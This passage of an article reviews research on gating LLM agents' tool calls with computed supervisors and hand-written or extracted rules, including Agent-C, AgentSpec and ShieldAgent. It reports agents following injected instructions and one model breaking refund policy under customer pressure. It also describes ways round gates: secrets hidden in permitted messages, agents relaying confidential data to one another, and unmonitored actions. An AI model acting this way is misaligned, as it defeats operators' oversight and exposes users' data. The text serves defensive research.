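| email customer, read file | allows both | allows both |
| read file, email customer | blocks the email | blocks the email |
| copying on, copying off, read file | allows all three | allows all three |
| copying on, read file, copy made | allows the first two, too late to stop the copy | blocks the reading |
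| read file, copying on, copy made | allows the first two, too late to stop the copy | blocks turning copying on |

The supervisor is computed by combining two facts: whether the agent has read a confidential file, and whether copying is on. This gives four states. The state in which both are true is unsafe, because the program may make a copy before the agent can turn copying off. Removing that state produces two rules that nobody wrote into the policy. The agent may not read a confidential file while copying is on, and it may not turn copying on after reading one.

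The rules become stricter if the gate can identify a confidential file only from its contents. The agent's request to open the file is still controllable, but the result is not, so the supervisor has to block the agent from opening any unlabelled file while copying is on.

The choice of marked states, the states that count as finishing a task, also matters. An agent might be barred from emailing customers once it has read a confidential file. If every task must end with such an email, reading the file makes finishing impossible, so a nonblocking supervisor will never allow it. If handing the task to a colleague also counts as finishing, the supervisor can allow the agent to read the file.

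### A release that completes by itself

Gu and Zhu's main example has the same structure. An agent prepares a software update, runs tests and a security scan, gets a person's approval and starts the release. An incident can freeze all releases at any time, and no update may go live during a freeze. Once the release has started, other software completes it without a further tool call.

The supervisor therefore cannot guarantee safety once a release is under way, since an incident may occur before the release completes. Gu and Zhu's algorithm finds that no safe supervisor can allow any release. If the supervisor also cannot prevent the reviewer from approving an update, no safe nonblocking supervisor exists, because the agent may be left with an approval it can never use.

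The remedy is to change the release system so that the software first prepares the update and then waits for a separate call to publish it. The gate can refuse that call during a freeze. The revised model has 32 reachable states, and the supervisor has to exclude only the two in which an update went live during a freeze.

Gu and Zhu represent the system with a *Petri net*, a diagram in which actions consume and produce marks. An approval adds a mark and a release uses it up, so one approval authorises one release. If the software recorded approval as a yes or no, an attacker could use the same approval twice. The mark can also carry a fingerprint of the approved update, so the agent cannot release a different one. This method works for any number of approvals, whereas a finite automaton needs a fixed maximum.

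A script replaced the language model in tests of the gate. It usually proposed the correct next step, but sometimes requested an immediate release, as a model might if it followed an injected instruction. In 10,000 runs at each attack rate, the gate allowed no unapproved releases. It also refused about 1.5 legitimate but premature proposals per run. The net's design rules out unapproved releases, and a scripted test provides little evidence about how a real model would respond to refusals.

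### An agent that asks again

When a supervisor disables an event in a factory, the event does not occur. When a supervisor blocks a call from a language model, however, the model receives an error message and may propose the same call again. Each attempt takes time and costs money. Gu and Zhu show that, under these conditions, a maximally permissive supervisor can hinder an agent more than a stricter one.

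In their example, an agent can reach its goal directly or through a room. It proposes entering the room with probability a. Inside, it proposes a forbidden action with probability b and otherwise proposes leaving for the goal. The maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent enter and refuses only the forbidden action. A stricter supervisor keeps the agent out of the room. The expected numbers of refusals are:

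permissive: ab / (1 − b)

strict: a / (1 − a)

When a is 0.5 and b is 0.9, the permissive supervisor refuses 4.5 proposals on average and the strict one refuses 1. If b is 0.5 instead, the permissive supervisor refuses only 0.5. An injected instruction that the agent rereads at every step could push b close to 1, and the permissive supervisor's disadvantage grows without limit as b approaches 1.

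Gu and Zhu compute the supervisor that hinders the agent least from estimates of how often the agent proposes each action. A wrong estimate may waste model calls but cannot make the supervisor unsafe, because the method only removes actions from a set already known to be safe. The calculation assumes that a refusal does not change what the agent proposes next, which is doubtful for a language model.

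It also assumes that the gate hides the list of permitted actions, although a preemptive shield works by giving the agent that list. Hiding the list improves security, since an attacker who injects an instruction could otherwise use the list to learn protected information. The gate still reveals some of this information each time it refuses a proposal.

### Rules written by hand

Most existing systems check calls against rules without computing a supervisor. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the system asks the user to confirm. The system can also stop the agent, carry out a prepared action or ask the language model to reconsider.

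Wang and colleagues wrote rules for 25 categories of risky code, using the risk descriptions that came with the test set. In 750 test cases, the agent tried to run a program 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. Human inspectors judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and allowed them, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, where the agent's programs turned out not to contain the relevant flaw. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91 per cent of the programs.

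In a second test, a simulated household robot received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The rules stopped all of them, but the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell by about four percentage points. Both results show how well rules work against dangers their writers have anticipated.

Checking a condition took one to three milliseconds, compared with about 10 to 25 seconds for a whole task. The checking time doesn't include the time a person needs to confirm an action or a model needs to reconsider it.

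Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C, whose rules can refer to the whole history of calls. One rule for an online shop requires that before the agent retrieves an order, it must have identified the customer, and that this customer must own the order. At each step, Agent-C does the following:

1. It reads the tool call that the model is writing, even before the call is complete.
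2. It looks up facts that the rules need, such as who owns the order.
3. It translates the history, the proposed call and the rules into logical formulas, and a solver checks whether they are compatible.
4. If they are not, the model has to write a different call. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C substitutes an error message that has no effect.

Agent-C accepts a call if some continuation of the history would satisfy the rules, but it does not check whether the real environment would allow that continuation. In the example of the copied folder, it would let the agent read the file because its logic allows for a continuation in which the program never makes another copy. A developer could prevent this with a rule that copying must be off before the agent reads the file, but would have to think of that rule, whereas supervisory control computes it.

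Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with another language model playing the customer. They also wrote 17 attacks for each setting. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the attacker's harmful task in 29 per cent of the retail attacks without enforcement, and in none with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C's calls always comply with its formal rules, so this result mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The test is weak evidence about attacks that the rules do not cover, because it included only 17 attacks per setting.

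Two other 2026 papers take a similar approach. *VIGIL* presents a monitor that evaluates an agent's whole run and makes each decision with one query to a solver. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* cites Schneider's 2000 paper.

### Rules extracted from documents

Companies already have policies written in ordinary language, but translating them into rules by hand takes time. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to write AgentSpec rules from descriptions and examples. Its rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code in new cases and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, they report a precision of 96 per cent and a recall of 71 per cent, so nearly all the alarms were justified, but the rules missed almost three in ten dangerous cases. The paper also gives 96 per cent as the share of dangerous cases stopped,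 which is hard to reconcile with a recall of 71 per cent.

Some rules were too narrow, protecting only the files named in the examples and missing similar ones. Others were too broad. Given a vague instruction not to pour liquids where it would be unsafe, the model banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) automates more of the process. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract policies from documents such as the European Union's AI Act and a company handbook, and turn them into temporal logic. The model then splits vague rules into more precise ones and merges duplicates, and people may correct the result. Despite its name, ShieldAgent does not solve a safety game.

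When the protected agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that kind of action. Language models and other tools determine whether each condition in the rules is true. A program then checks the rules, and a statistical model combines the results using learned weights. Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules may be wrong, and strictly enforcing every rule could cause many false alarms. ShieldAgent approves the action if taking it scores well enough compared with not taking it.

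On its own test set of about 3,000 recorded runs, ShieldAgent identified 90 per cent of the violated rules and wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of safe runs. Even that false-alarm rate could be a burden in practice. If ten runs in a thousand were harmful, the 990 safe ones would produce about 48 false alarms.

ShieldAgent's results were weaker when it gave feedback to a working agent. The table compares the share of runs that broke the policy in this test with the other two systems' results. ShieldAgent's share counts only runs in which the agent completed its task.

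| System and test | Policy broken without it | Policy broken with it | Useful tasks completed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | 0 to 79% of dangerous tasks, by category | 0% | 59% before, 54% after | about 1 millisecond per check |
| Agent-C, retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 0% | 77% before, 80% after | not reported |
| Agent-C, retail, Qwen3-32B | 62% | 0% | 26% before, 53% after | 480 seconds per task instead of 333, with airline tasks included |
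| ShieldAgent, software development site | 77% | 49% | not reported | 31 to 34 seconds per recorded run |
| ShieldAgent, map site | 32% | 20% | not reported | 31 to 34 seconds per recorded run |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems by their results. Agent-C's gain in useful tasks depends partly on the definition of "useful", since Kamath and colleagues count a task only if the agent completed it without breaking the policy. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may break the policies more or less often.

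These systems draw on the older theories to different degrees. The *AgentSpec* paper cites work on runtime enforcement by Falcone and Marchand, but nothing on supervisory control or on shields for learning agents. Chen and colleagues say that control barrier functions inspired ShieldAgent's test for approving an action. Gu and Zhu cite Ramadge and Wonham as well as both founding papers on shields.

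### What explicit rules offer

Supporters of these methods can point to a refund case in Kamath and colleagues' tests. The shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions, but it tried to issue a refund to PayPal when a customer who had paid by credit card insisted. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

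The formal version of this policy is one line long. An auditor can read it, look up the original payment method and check whether the refusal was correct. If the rule is wrong, the company can change it and test the new version on old cases. There is no comparable way to inspect or correct a rule inside a neural network.

### Vague policies and uncertain facts

The refund policy is unusually easy to formalise. "Be considerate to customers" has no obvious translation into tool calls, and even what counts as "confidential" may depend on context. Supporters can reply that an enforcer needs to cover only the few critical requirements, as in Bloem and colleagues' original shield, and that people can review those rules before use. This reply is convincing for payments and access to records, but less so for an assistant that could do harm mainly through what it writes.

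A precise rule may still depend on an uncertain fact. If a statistical classifier decides which files are confidential and misses one in ten, the supervisor enforces the policy perfectly, but only for the other nine. This is a form of partial observation, since the supervisor doesn't detect that an agent reading the missed file has been exposed to confidential data. Labels from the people who own the files would be more reliable, though many companies have unlabelled files.

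ShieldAgent depends even more on statistics, because its final decision combines learned weights. The protected agent and the enforcer may then make the same mistakes, especially if they use similar language models. Chen and colleagues' tests suggest that such an enforcer is still better than none, but its measured error rates are not a guarantee.

### An unknown plant

Nobody can model everything that an agent with access to the internet might affect. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) covers a much easier case, in which a language model proposes settings for a chemical process. A safety gate has a simulation of the equipment, so it can predict the effects of each proposal 30 minutes ahead and check them against nine constraints. The title uses "supervisory control" in the process industry's sense of choosing targets for lower-level controllers,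 not in Ramadge and Wonham's sense.

Gu and Zhu address this by modeling only the facts that safety depends on, such as approvals, budgets and freezes. Someone still has to identify the calls that start something the gate cannot stop. The gate must also interpret each call correctly, which Gu and Zhu consider the part most likely to go wrong. For example, the gate might mistake a request to delete the live database for a request to delete a test copy.

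General-purpose tools make this harder. A call to run a program can have almost any effect, so the gate would have to analyse the program. Developers could offer narrower tools, such as one that can only issue refunds, but this would make the agent less flexible.

### Actions the gate cannot judge

Gu and Zhu's guarantee assumes that every consequential action passes through the gate, because the gate cannot control actions that never reach it. They rely on a sandbox to isolate the agent and a separate trusted program to hold the passwords that the tools need. The sandbox needs as much scrutiny as the gate, because a proof about the gate does not rule out flaws in the sandbox.

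The gate must also receive reports of outside events in time. If nobody reports an incident, the gate will allow a release during a freeze, and no sandbox can prevent that. Gu and Zhu suggest that the gate query the incident system directly before each release.

A harmful action can also pass through the gate in a permitted form. An agent might put a secret in a message that it is allowed to send, or a reviewer might approve a malicious update. Gu and Zhu leave both cases outside their guarantee. If a company runs several agents, one may read a confidential file and describe it to another, which then sends the email. The gate would have to treat the second agent as exposed to the file too.

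### What would settle the matter

The tests so far use scripts, simulated customers or artificial websites. A better test would give agents realistic tasks in a closed copy of a company's systems, with attackers who know the rules and adapt to them. Researchers could run the same agent with no enforcer, with a monitor that checks each call, and with a supervisor computed from the policy and a model of the systems. People who did not write the formal rules should judge whether the agent violated the original policy. They would need records from the systems as well as from the enforcer, to find actions that bypassed it.

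Existing test sets may not record enough information to test this kind of supervision. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied temporal rules to two collections of agent security tests and concluded that enforcing rules about an agent's history requires trustworthy records of where data came from, and test sets that include them. Without such records, nobody can determine whether an outgoing message contained text from a confidential file.

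The researchers could then sort the violations by cause. If most came from actions that bypassed the gate or from wrong labels, companies would gain more from better sandboxes and records than from better supervisors. If many came from permitted calls followed by events that the gate could not stop, the version with the computed supervisor should have far fewer violations than the one that checks each call. That result would justify the work of modelling the systems, provided the supervisor still let the agents finish about as many tasks.
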